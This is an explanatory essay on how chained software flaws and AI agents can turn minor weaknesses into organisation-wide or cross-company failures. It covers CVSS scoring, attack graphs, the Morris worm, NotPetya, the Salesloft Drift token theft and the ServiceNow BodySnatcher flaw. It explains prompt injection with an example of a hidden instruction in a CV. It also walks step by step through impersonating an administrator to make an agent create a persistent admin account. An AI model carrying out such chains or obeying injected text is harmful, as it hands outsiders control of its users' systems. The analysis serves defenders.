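# Do small application flaws become systemic failures when AI agents can chain actions?

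## How software flaws are rated and how attackers combine them

The question is whether an AI agent can turn one weak identity check in a business program into the failure of a whole company, or of many at once. In October 2025, the security firm AppOmni reported such a case to the software maker ServiceNow. AppOmni's researcher judged the first weaknesses a "relatively minimal" risk on their own, but combined with an agent that could create records, they gave an outsider full control.

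In security work, a flaw is a bug, weak setting or excessive permission that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Software makers usually find, rate and fix flaws one at a time. Each flaw gets a severity score from 0 to 10, and customers tend to install the fixes for the highest-scoring flaws first. But attackers combine flaws into an attack chain, a sequence of steps in which each step supplies what the next one needs. Some chains include a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker when attackers first use it, but a chain can also consist entirely of old, published flaws and ordinary permissions.

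In an invented example, an attacker guesses the password of a trainee at an accounting firm. The trainee's account opens only the holiday calendar, but a bug in the calendar program lets any user become its administrator. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights than the account or program was supposed to have. On the calendar's server, the attacker finds a key to the payroll database and uses it to log in. Moving from the first system entered to others, usually with credentials or trust found on the way, is called lateral movement. The key is a standing credential, meaning a password, key or token that stays valid for a long time and works for whoever holds it. Finally, the attacker creates a new account with an inconspicuous name, so changing the trainee's password will not keep the attacker out. This is persistence, or access that survives after the first way in is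 closed. Under least privilege, the rule that each account or program gets only the rights its task needs, the calendar server would have held no payroll key and the attacker would have got no further than the calendar.

An AI agent is a language model, connected to tools, that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal. Each action it takes through a program interface, such as reading a file or creating a record, is a tool call. If the firm uses an agent to sort incoming mail and open accounts for new staff, an outsider no longer needs the trainee's password. An email may be enough, because the agent reads it. Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent then follows as an instruction. The Record, a computer security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview.

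Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) trace the problem to the models themselves. Developers can train a model to favour its owner's instructions, or mark which text is only data, but the underlying technology has no built-in separation between instructions and data, according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The officials recommend thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a highly privileged program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the agency also warned that developers may never fully stop prompt injection as they can stop SQL injection, the older trick of hiding database commands in a web form. In the accounting firm, the agent is allowed to open accounts and the sender of the email is not, so the sender only has to get the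 agent to do it.

### Rating one flaw at a time

Most severity scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. Under its current rules, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst answers two sets of questions about a flaw. The first set covers how easy the flaw is to exploit: whether an attacker can reach it across the internet or needs access to the machine, whether they need an account beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. The second covers the damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether anyone can tamper with it) and availability (whether the service still runs). The answers produce a base score, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels low from 0.1 to 3.9, medium up to 6.9,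 high up to 8.9 and critical from 9.0.

CVSS scores rest on expert judgement. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), its working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the severity of the groups. It then used those comparisons to rank the groups with the algorithm that chess federations use to rate players. Every item the experts compared described a single flaw. FIRST also warns that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Customers can adjust it for known attacks and for the layout of their own network, which only they know. Vendors and the NVD typically publish the base score without those adjustments.

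Several of the scoring rules make sense for a single flaw but leave out information about a chain. A flaw gets a lower score if the attacker needs an account first, and FIRST treats how the attacker got the account as out of scope. In a chain, the previous step supplies the account. Analysts also assume the attacker already knows everything about the flaw, and the rating for attack complexity does not account for how much time or how many attempts an attack takes. A tool that makes searching and retrying much easier would therefore not, by itself, change any flaw's base score.

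FIRST also asks analysts to score only the outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, and gives the example of two flaws that both reveal an administrator's password. In the first, a stranger on the internet gets the password from a web server. The analyst does not know whether the attacker can log in with it anywhere, and therefore counts only the loss of confidentiality. In the second, a user already logged in to the machine gets the password and can clearly use it, so the analyst also counts the loss of integrity and availability. Both flaws score high, at 8.8 and 8.5, but the first score leaves out any damage from using the password. An attacker with an AI agent can have it search for a login page that accepts the password.

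CVSS exists to rate individual vulnerabilities, but FIRST also offers advice on rating chains of them, which it describes as "not a formal metric". An analyst may combine two scores by taking the easiest way in and the worst damage. In FIRST's example, flaw A does serious harm but requires an account on the machine. Flaw B does little harm but lets an attacker without an account run code remotely if a user interacts in some limited way. An attacker who uses B and then A can do serious harm remotely without an account, because B supplies the local access that A requires. The analyst should publish the separate scores beside the combined one, and may list the kinds of flaw that are often chained with the one in question.

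This works well once somebody has noticed that B leads to A. But the method includes no way to find such pairs, and the analyst who rates A may never have heard of B if it is in another company's product. Version 4.0 does cover damage to a "subsequent system" beyond the flawed one, so the rating for a virtual machine bug that exposes the computer running it includes the harm to both. However, FIRST draws the boundaries around a product. For instance, it does not usually count a web application and the database behind it as two systems because it assumes they share credentials, although attackers also use shared credentials to move between systems.

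### Mapping the paths

Researchers were working on this gap long before language models were connected to tools. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States complained that existing scanning programs gave administrators a list of items to fix but missed linked attacks, which could do more harm than individual ones. They proposed an attack graph. Each point in the graph is a state of the attack, defined by which machines the attacker has reached, with what rights, and what they have changed so far. Each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. A computer would draw the graph from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's abilities. Any route from start to goal is an attack, even if nobody has used it before.

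The arrows need not represent flaws. An attacker who controls a normal user's account can do whatever that user can, and Phillips and Swiler drew those actions as arrows too. They argued that this would let administrators see risky paths even where parts of the path contain no vulnerability. Those parts have no severity score, because severity scores rate vulnerabilities.

Oleg Sheyner and colleagues automated the drawing in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. They used model checking, a technique for proving that a circuit or program can never enter a forbidden state. Here, the forbidden state was an intruder having administrator rights on a database computer. An ordinary model checker stops at the first counterexample, so they altered theirs to return all of them.

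Their test network had two computers behind a firewall and four kinds of attack step. In one of the paths it produced, the intruder takes over the first computer through a bug in its remote-login service, uses a weak setting on the second to make it trust the first, logs in from the first to the second without a password, and then uses a local bug to become administrator. The third step is something legitimate users normally do. An alarm system monitored traffic from outside but not traffic between the two computers, so it could not detect the intruder after the first step. Using made-up detection rates, Sheyner and colleagues calculated that the intruder's best plan would succeed unnoticed 20% of the time. An extra monitor on the link between the two computers cut that to 2.5%, while one on the database computer cut it only to 16%. An administrator could not have worked out where to put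 the monitor from scores for the four steps.

The method was hard to scale up. The small network had 101 reachable states, and the program ran in about 5 seconds. The researchers then added two computers, four more kinds of attack step, some new flaws and more flexible firewall settings. The graph grew to 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows and took two hours to produce, although an inefficient part of their program took up most of that time and the model checking took only five minutes. Three years later, *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found that no system had analysed a network of more than 20 computers, while large organisations have 10,000 to 100,000. A full graph includes every order in which an attacker could take over the machines, so the number of routes grows combinatorially with the number of machines, even on a simple network without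 internal barriers.

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann and colleagues, 2002) made the graph dramatically smaller by assuming monotonicity, which means that no action an attacker takes interferes with their ability to take any other. The program then needs to record only what the attacker has gained, not the order in which they gained it. Even so, Lippmann and Ingols put the practical limit at a few hundred computers. They suggested merging similar machines into one, or drawing only as much of the graph as a particular security decision requires. They also noted that an analyst had to write down what each attack step needs and what it yields, which took anything from ten minutes to several hours per step. Language models can read the same written descriptions of flaws, so this part of the work has presumably become much easier for both attackers and defenders.

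A larger graph is a bigger problem for a defender who wants to see every path than for an attacker who needs only one. Phillips and Swiler noted that standard algorithms find the single easiest route quickly. But their program starts with a complete description of the network, whereas an intruder has to discover the network by trial and error, which takes time and can alert defenders. Defenders also don't need to list every path if they can find a step that all paths share. In the small network above, the intruder needed three of the four kinds of step, so removing any one of those three would have stopped the attack. Finding the smallest set of steps to remove is computationally hard in general, but the same researchers gave a fast method for finding a set that is sufficient.

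### Cheap retries and closed links

Suppose a company has 100 known flaws. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways to use two of them one after the other, and 9,900 × 98 = 970,200 ways to use three. Most of these sequences fail because one flaw doesn't provide what the next requires, but no security team will check nearly a million sequences by hand to find the ones that work.

If a chain has four steps that fit together and each works half the time, the whole chain works in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25% of tries, or one in sixteen. The chance that 50 independent tries all fail is 0.9375 to the power of 50, or about 4%, so the attacker has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender has blocked one of the four steps completely, the chain fails no matter how many times the attacker tries.

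Attackers also need fewer attempts if they can keep their progress after a failure. If an attack has four steps and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who must start over after every failure needs an average of 30 attempts at single steps to complete the attack, compared with eight for one who can repeat only the failed step.

The 96% figure holds only if tries are independent, which real tries are not. Phillips and Swiler allowed multiplying probabilities only where independence is a fair assumption, and they warned that break-ins to different users' accounts are highly correlated. Repeated attacks on one company are also correlated, because its settings change little from day to day. If half of all companies have closed one link in the chain, and a try works 12.5% of the time against the rest, a single try against a company picked at random still has a 6.25%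 chance of success. Fifty tries against that company have only about a 50% chance of at least one success, because no try can work if the company has closed the link.

Alarms also limit what an attacker can gain by trying again. If tries are otherwise independent but one failure in ten leads the defender to lock the attacker out, the chance of success levels off at 40%, however many times the attacker tries. Dependence between tries can also help the attacker, since a person or an agent that learns from a failed attempt does better on the next. And if 50 companies run the same product with the same settings, an attacker who gets into one can probably get into the rest. The average number of break-ins may be no higher than if the companies differed, but attackers will tend to get into all of the companies or none.

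### Reach, and the agent's place in the chain

Systemic failure is harm that spreads from one flawed component, and it can occur at three levels. At level 1, the harm reaches a whole organisation, as when the flaw in the holiday calendar leads to an attacker controlling the accounting firm's systems. At level 2, it reaches many customers of one product because they all run the same flawed software. At level 3, it spreads from one organisation to another because access to the first provides a way into the next, perhaps through a credential that a supplier holds or an update that it sends out. Levels 2 and 3 can overlap, since the customers at level 2 are also separate organisations.

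The levels measure a failure's reach and are a poor guide to its damage. Deleting one hospital's records is a level 1 failure, but it could be far worse than leaking email addresses from a thousand firms. The levels apply to exposure as well as harm. A researcher who shows that a flaw would have given an attacker access to every customer's system has found a level 2 exposure, which becomes a level 2 failure only if someone uses the flaw. The base score is little help in telling the levels apart, because FIRST puts the number of customers affected outside the scope of CVSS.

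An AI agent can play two different roles in such a failure. It can be a tool inside the victim's own software that an attacker misuses, like the agent that opens accounts at the accounting firm. The attacker may then be a person who uses no AI. The risk in this case depends on which rights the agent has, who can put text where the agent will read it, and whether a human has to approve its actions. The agent can also carry out the attack itself, searching for flaws, trying them and using whatever it finds, against a victim who may not use AI at all. The risk then depends on how well the agent keeps going through a long sequence of steps, how soon somebody notices, and what the model's maker has done to prevent such use.

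In the toy calculation, an attacking agent adds tries and may raise the odds at each step, but it cannot get through a link that is really closed. A badly restricted agent in the victim's software can open a link that was closed before the company installed the agent. One attack can also involve both, as when an attacker's agent writes the email that the victim's agent reads.

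## Three attacks that spread without AI agents: the Morris worm, NotPetya and Salesloft Drift

People and fixed programs were chaining flaws for decades before anyone connected a language model to tools. Three of their attacks reached level 3, where harm spreads across separate organisations. The Morris worm (1988) followed rules its author had written in advance. The people behind NotPetya (2017) spent months preparing, then left the rest of the attack to a program. In the theft from Salesloft Drift customers (2025), people made the decisions and used scripts to help.

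### The Morris worm, November 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began copying itself between computers on the Internet, then a network of about 60,000 machines used mainly by researchers. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written the program, and a jury convicted him of computer fraud in 1990. Security researchers call a program that spreads by itself a worm, although several early reports called this one a "virus".

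GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes four ways the Morris worm got into computers. One was a testing feature in a common mail program. If the software's supplier or the local administrator had left the feature on, a stranger could address a message to a program instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run the contents. According to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the computer maker Sun shipped its machines with the feature on. MIT's own campus computing project had switched it off.

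The worm also got in through a bug in "finger", a service for looking up a user's full name or telephone extension. The service accepted more text than it had room for, and the excess overwrote the part of memory that determined what the program did next. The attack worked only on VAX computers running one version of the Unix operating system, and on Sun machines it crashed the service. When the worm got in this way at MIT, it ran as "nobody", an account that by convention has almost no rights.

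The worm could use the other two routes only once it was already on a machine. Unix kept every user's encrypted password in a file that any program could read. The worm encrypted its guesses and compared them with the file, which left no trace in the security logs. It tried blank passwords and variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the computer's own dictionary. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that a few sites found more than half of their passwords quickly broken this way. But each correct guess gave the worm only one more ordinary user's account.

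The worm's last route was trust between machines. To save typing, users could list computers from which they could log in without a password. GAO points out that this is a convenience and not a software hole. A stranger couldn't use it, because the login had to come from a listed computer, but a worm already running on a listed computer could log in without a password.

The program chained these together. It entered a machine through mail or finger, read the lists of trusted computers there to find its next targets, and guessed passwords. When a guess was right, it tried the same password on that user's accounts elsewhere, since many people used one password for everything. It needed only an ordinary user's rights to keep spreading. Eichin and Rochlis found that it almost never gained administrator rights and did not try to get them.

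Not all of these flaws were small. Under today's scoring rules, the mail and finger bugs would probably rate high or critical, since both let a stranger run a program without an account. But they could reach only a limited number of machines. In his first report on the attack, *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) counted flaws in only two server programs, and the worm could run on only two families of computer, the Sun 3 and the VAX. The worm then used passwords and trust between machines to spread to computers where neither bug was present.

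Nobody steered the worm after its release. On each target it tried a trusted login, then finger, then mail, until one of them worked. Between rounds of password guessing, it resumed attacking other machines. It shuffled its lists of targets, so copies on different machines usually attacked in different orders.

The Morris worm crossed the United States several times in less than seven hours. The first infection at Cornell was at about 5 p.m. By 6.30 p.m. a machine in Pittsburgh had infected one at the RAND Corporation in California. Stanford found the worm at 9 p.m., Berkeley just after 10 and the University of Utah shortly before midnight.

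#### How many machines?

The usual estimate that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers has a weak basis. On the evening after the release, two MIT officials told a television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 had caught the worm. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked with them, call the 10% "a pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied it to the whole Internet, and some then wrote that "at least" 6,000 machines had been hit. But other sites had a different mix of computers from MIT's. GAO found no official count, but reported that a Harvard researcher who asked users across the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

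The number of infected machines had to double roughly every hour to grow from one to between an estimated 1,000 and 6,000 in about twelve hours.

The harm was mostly lost time. The worm destroyed no files and sent no stolen data to its author, but it kept reinfecting machines until some could do no other work. NASA's Ames Research Center put its losses at $72,500 and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000, while the Harvard researcher's estimate for the whole Internet ran from $100,000 to $10 million. A slightly different program would have spread just as far, and experts told GAO that it could have erased files or quietly changed them for weeks.

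The worm reached level 2 because it hit many users of the same software, and level 3 because it spread between institutions through trusted logins and reused passwords.

#### Closing one route, and closing all of them

Defenders first found the mail route, and many closed it. Berkeley researchers sent out a fix for the mail program before 6 a.m. on 3 November. That afternoon, staff at Purdue University found that patched machines had been reinfected by another route. Eichin and Rochlis list several defences that worked only in combination, including fixing the mail program, shutting down the finger service and replacing weak passwords.

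Two simpler measures each worked on their own, without repairing any of the flaws, because they blocked a step that every route shared. The worm had to build itself on each new machine from a small piece of source code, so Berkeley also suggested renaming the standard program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Purdue later found that an empty folder with the right name, in the place where the worm tried to write its file, stopped it from spreading to the machine.

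The worm could not infect some sites. It attacked the University of Pennsylvania's machines just before 11 p.m. and, according to Spafford's chronology, made 210 attempts there over the next twelve hours. All of them failed because none of the machines was susceptible.

Other sites cut off their mail, which blocked the instructions for removing the worm but left it other routes to spread. A Harvard student whom Morris had telephoned posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 a.m. with three steps for blocking the worm, but a mail relay that was offline for most of the crisis delayed the message for about 20 hours.

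### NotPetya, June 2017

On 27 June 2017, computers across Ukraine began to restart and display a ransom demand. Researchers named the program responsible NotPetya. Paying the ransom did not help, because the program had scrambled the disks with no working way to restore them. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military.

The NotPetya attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine use to file their taxes. They had broken into the systems of its maker, a small company in Kyiv, and could add code to the updates it sent to customers. The security firm ESET found a hidden back door in three updates from April, May and June 2017. So for weeks the attackers had access to any company that had installed one of these updates, which is normally good security practice.

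Once NotPetya was running on one computer, it spread through the organisation's internal network in two ways. It collected the passwords that Windows kept in memory for people who had logged in to that computer, and used them to log in to other machines through normal administration features. It also exploited a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service that Microsoft had issued a fix for in March.

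Microsoft had rated the Windows file-sharing flaw critical. It let an attacker run code on an unpatched machine across a network, without an account or any action by a user. The US National Security Agency had developed a tool to exploit it, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the tool in April, and another worm, WannaCry, had used it around the world in May. NotPetya is therefore poor evidence that minor bugs can add up to a disaster, but better evidence of what happens when a serious bug has been fixed on most machines but not all. If an administrator had recently logged in to the one unpatched computer in an office, NotPetya could take the password from that computer and use it to log in to the patched ones. The patch did not protect them from this, because NotPetya was using a valid administrator password.

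The people behind NotPetya chose the target and the entry point, and they waited for months. Once released, the program spread from machine to machine by fixed rules, as the Morris worm had, but on faster networks. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) reports that it took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and part of a major transport hub in 16 seconds, which was too fast for any security team to respond.

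The best-known victim was Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Greenberg traces the infection to Maersk's office in Odesa, where a finance executive had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed on a single computer. From there, NotPetya spread through Maersk's global network and stopped work at 17 of its 76 port terminals. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Maersk put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

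Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended on luck. The company had about 150 servers that held the directory of its users and their access rights, and they copied changes to each other so that any one could replace another. NotPetya wiped all but one, in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. This backup plan would work only if the servers failed separately, but they shared a network, software and administrators, so they failed together.

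The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg. Greenberg lists losses of about $2.3 billion for six large companies, including Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx. Most of the estimate therefore consists of losses at other organisations, many of which never published a figure.

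NotPetya caused level 1 failures at many companies. It was also a level 2 failure, because M.E.Doc's customers all received the same back door, and a level 3 failure, because a break-in at one small supplier gave the attackers access to all of them.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

The third attack involved Drift, a chatbot from Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. The attack used no worm, and no one has reported a software flaw at the customers' end. Drift answers questions from visitors to a company's website and estimates how likely they are to buy. It can also copy what visitors say into the company's account at Salesforce, a widely used online service for keeping customer records (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

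To connect the two, a customer approves the link once, and Drift receives a token under the OAuth standard. Drift can then use the token to read or write records without anybody typing a password. Drift needed a token for each customer that used the connection, so Salesloft's systems held a large collection of these standing credentials.

The theft began outside Salesforce, in Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing program code. Salesloft reported on its *Trust Center*, the web page where it posted updates, that an attacker had access to the account from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The guest user could have helped the attacker keep access. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March. It also found that the attacker had used GitHub access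 tokens to search for stored secrets and had taken some of them.

The attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems at Amazon Web Services and took the customers' tokens. The attacker may have used secrets from the GitHub account to get in, but Salesloft has not described this step. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that it was also unknown how the attacker had entered the GitHub account. CyberScoop noted then that Salesloft was still withholding key details. Without them, nobody outside the investigation can say whether the first weakness was small.

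From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from one customer's Salesforce account after another. In Google's public warning, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) say the problem did not stem from a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. They believe the attacker mainly wanted to find more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens.

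Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, also wrote of hundreds of organisations. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected, according to The Hacker News, but many companies have no reason to announce such a theft unless the law requires it.

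#### One victim's timeline

Cloudflare published unusually detailed logs of the attack. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August and requested a list of the record types it contained. The next evening, they looked at how support cases were structured. On 14 August they counted accounts, contacts and users within 13 seconds. The next query in the published log came more than four hours later. After another six and a half hours, they made three requests in eight seconds, covering the organisation, its users and the limits Salesforce places on automated requests. Cloudflare believes the attacker wanted to stay within those limits to avoid detection.

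The attacker did nothing more for nearly 48 hours, then returned on 16 August to count the support cases. On 17 August they logged in from a different server, counted the cases again and started a bulk export, which took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Less than half a minute later they deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

The copying took up about one two-thousandth of the 109 hours between the first login and the end of the export. The short bursts look like the work of scripts, and Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that the attacker used a tool written in Python. The long gaps suggest that people were reading results, working on other victims or sleeping. Drift was sold as an AI product, but its chatbot had no known part in the theft. Google and Cloudflare both describe a human attacker or group using scripts, and neither reports an AI agent choosing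 the steps.

Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. The attacker would have gained little by exporting the data faster, because no one was trying to stop them at the time.

#### Where the chain stopped

The attack reached many customers of one product (level 2) by spreading from a supplier into separate organisations (level 3). It could have spread further, because Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its own services in the stolen text, and these would have given access to its customers' accounts. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them. On 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker tried a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare could not tell whether that token came from an earlier Drift victim.

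Some boundaries limited the Drift attack. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main application and confirmed that the company had separated it from Drift. The attacker also used Drift tokens to read email in what Google calls a very small number of its business customers' accounts, but these tokens gave access only to mailboxes that a customer had specifically connected to Drift. The Salesforce tokens gave broader access. At Cloudflare, a single token let the attacker export the text of the company's support cases.

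The response also caused disruption. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although investigators had found no malicious activity there, so the product's users could not synchronise their records until September. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September.

### Fixed programs and human operators

A worm's great advantage is that every computer it infects starts attacking others. Once Morris had released his program, the thousandth infection took him no more effort than the first. Human operators do not multiply like this, and someone has to attend to each new victim unless all the victims are alike.

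The Drift customers kept their data in the same service, under mostly the same headings and behind the same kind of token, so a script that worked on one would work on most. If the customers had differed enough that an operator needed two hours for each of 700 organisations, the attack would have taken 1,400 hours of work, or about 16 people working eight hours a day for the 11 days of the theft. Nobody has published how many people took part or how much attention each victim got, though Cloudflare may have received more than most.

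A fixed program can act quickly, but it cannot respond to anything its author did not foresee. The Morris worm made all 210 of its attempts at the University of Pennsylvania even though none could succeed. When its finger attack failed on Sun machines, it could not produce another version, although Spafford thought a programmer could have written one within hours. The worst mistake was in the code meant to stop several copies from running on one machine. One copy in seven never checked for others, and those that did check kept guessing passwords for a while before they quit. A machine in Utah that normally had fewer than ten programs waiting for the processor soon had about a hundred. Eichin and Rochlis conclude that people noticed the worm so quickly because of this overload. An operator watching the first few infections could have seen the problem and slowed the worm down, but Morris had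 no way to do this.

The attackers who stole data from Drift's customers could adapt. They found out how much data there was and how fast they could take it, changed servers before the export and tried to remove the evidence. They also moved through quite different systems, from a code account to a cloud system to hundreds of customer databases. Nobody could have written a program in March to follow the whole route without already knowing what the code account would reveal. But the attackers took 139 days, from 22 March to 8 August, to start stealing customer data.

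NotPetya's makers also used people for the unfamiliar part of the work and a program for the repetitive part. Software could spread in seconds, but only by methods that someone had already built in. Finding a new route through an unfamiliar system required people, and it went at their pace. An AI agent differs from both if it can work out a route for each victim without an operator's attention.

The Morris worm was a fixed program that behaved the same way everywhere, so a folder with the right name could protect any machine from it, and Purdue could send the instructions to everyone. A trick like that works against an operator who can change methods only until the operator notices it. Cancelling the Drift tokens was a more durable defense, because no change of script could make them work again.

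## ServiceNow, 2025: a weak identity check and an agent that could create any record

A single secret worked for every customer that had installed the affected ServiceNow product, whereas the thieves who robbed Drift's customers needed a separate token for each one. Aaron Costello, head of security research at AppOmni, found this flaw in October 2025 and built an attack on it, which he named BodySnatcher. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the flaw as CVE-2025-12420, with a severity score of 9.3. Only Costello is reported to have carried out the attack. Most of what is known about the steps comes from his write-up, because ServiceNow has published only a short description.

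ServiceNow sells a platform that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal business. When an employee reports a broken laptop, the platform stores the request as a record in a table. It also stores its users and their rights as records in other tables. Every customer has a separate installation. ServiceNow hosts some of these, and customers run the rest.

### How the chat interface identified people

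Virtual Agent is ServiceNow's chatbot. The original version worked out what a user wanted and picked a workflow that a developer had written in advance, such as resetting a password or ordering equipment. Despite its name, it was not an AI agent in the sense used here. According to *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* (Willing, 2026), people long considered it fairly low risk because it couldn't do anything the developer had left out.

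Employees can use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so ServiceNow has to identify both the program passing on a message and the employee who wrote it. The program identifies itself with a fixed secret, similar to a password. To identify the employee, a customer can turn on automatic linking, which matches the chat user to a ServiceNow account. From then on, the chatbot acts with that account's rights. Unless the linking step includes its own check, this is safe only while nobody but the chat program has the secret.

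ServiceNow later added AI agents to the platform in a product called Now Assist. It reused the chatbot's interface to let agents from other companies assign work to Now Assist agents, and it shipped the new connections with their identity settings already filled in.

### What each weakness was worth

The first weakness was that these connections used the same standing credential in every installation. Anyone who had it could send messages to any customer's chatbot through the new connections, but with the credential alone, the chatbot still treated the sender as an outsider without rights.

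Senders got those rights through automatic linking. If a sender presented the secret and an employee's email address, ServiceNow linked them to that employee's account. The new connections did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone app, and the sender never saw the company's normal login page. An outsider needed the secret to exploit this weakness, but could then talk to the chatbot as any employee, including an administrator.

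Costello still judged the risk from these two problems "relatively minimal". The worst use he described was a form of phishing. If a company let its chatbot hand conversations to a human, an outsider could send the support desk a message in a trusted colleague's name. But the desk's replies went to a preset address the outsider did not control, so they could not answer questions or know whether anyone had believed the message. Costello may have slightly underestimated the risk, since some companies may have built chatbot workflows that can do more.

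The third weakness was a route from the chat interface to the agents. ServiceNow had built a separate interface for outside agents, which required a ServiceNow account. The software behind it rewrote each request in the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue. AppOmni found that a message sent through the chat interface could start an agent in the same way without passing the login check. The agent only had to be switched on, and the user had to have permission to run it, although customers generally believed that an agent could run only where somebody had deployed it. For a real employee, this would have been an odd way to start an agent they could already use, but it became dangerous when the platform was wrong about who the user was.

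This route was harder to find than the first two weaknesses. ServiceNow stops customers from opening the relevant workflow in its design tool, so Costello had to work out what it did from related code, some of which he could not read. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that he used no AI tools to discover the flaw. Once he understood one installation, he did not have to repeat the work for others, because ServiceNow had supplied the same parts to every customer with the product.

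The last weakness was an example agent that came with the AI product and had a tool that could create records in any table. The agent worked with the rights of whoever called it, so it gave a real administrator no new power. But because ServiceNow keeps accounts and rights in tables, the agent could create another administrator when it ran with an administrator's rights.

A security team could have examined the agent's tool and found no bug. It was an ordinary permission, like those that Phillips and Swiler drew as arrows in their attack graphs.

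### From a borrowed identity to a permanent account

In his demonstration, Costello presented the shared secret and an administrator's email address, and the platform linked him to the administrator's account. He then used the chat interface to start the example agent and told it to create a new user and give that user administrator rights.

Costello had to do this without seeing any replies, since they went to the preset address. To give the new user its rights, the agent needed the internal reference that ServiceNow had just assigned to the account, and Costello couldn't see that reference. But he had asked the agent to create the account and grant the rights together, so it kept the reference from the first task and used it in the second.

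The agent also stopped twice to ask for confirmation, once before creating the account and once before assigning the rights. ServiceNow had set the tool to "supervised", meaning that a person had to approve each use. Costello could not see these requests either, but he knew roughly when they would come and what they would ask, so he was able to approve both. The platform accepted his approvals because it had identified him as the administrator, so asking the same user to confirm could not stop the attack. Approval by a second person, or even a message to the real administrator's phone, might have stopped it here.

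Costello took the last step without an agent. He reset the new account's password with the ordinary forgotten-password function, logged in and confirmed that he was an administrator. He could now see everything on the screen and no longer needed the chat interface.

The borrowed identity would have stopped working as soon as ServiceNow changed the secret, but the new account made the attack persistent because it did not depend on the secret. If anyone had created such an account before the fix, it would have remained afterward unless the customer noticed and deleted it.

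Costello argues that single sign-on, the one central login that some companies require employees to use for all their programs, would not have done much to block the final step. An attacker could have told the agent to weaken the login settings too, or used it to open another way to the data that needed no login. AppOmni's write-up describes these possibilities without demonstrating them.

As Willing points out, the attack needed no clever prompt injection. ServiceNow's agent received a real instruction through a channel meant for instructions, from someone the platform had identified as an administrator, and carried it out correctly. Training the model to resist trickery would probably have made no difference, because the platform had misidentified the sender before the agent received the message. Because the attack didn't have to trick the model, it was also more reliable than many prompt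 injections, where the same text may work on one try and fail on the next.

### The fix and the ten weeks before publication

AppOmni reported the problem on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged it the same day. On 30 October, ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials, removed the example agent and emailed its customers. It also published a short advisory, but The Stack found that it was behind a customer-only portal.

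The public learned of the flaw on 12 January 2026, 74 days after the fix. GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), shows that ServiceNow had reserved the number on 28 October, before the fix went out, but had not published the entry. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security passed the warning on a day after publication in its *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026). According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that it had waited to give customers who run their own installations time to update. The entry appeared two days before Costello's write-up was due.

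The delay was reasonable because Costello's write-up contains enough detail for others to repeat the attack, and a customer who had not yet updated would have been an easy target. But security staff who use public scores to choose what to fix had no score for this flaw until January.

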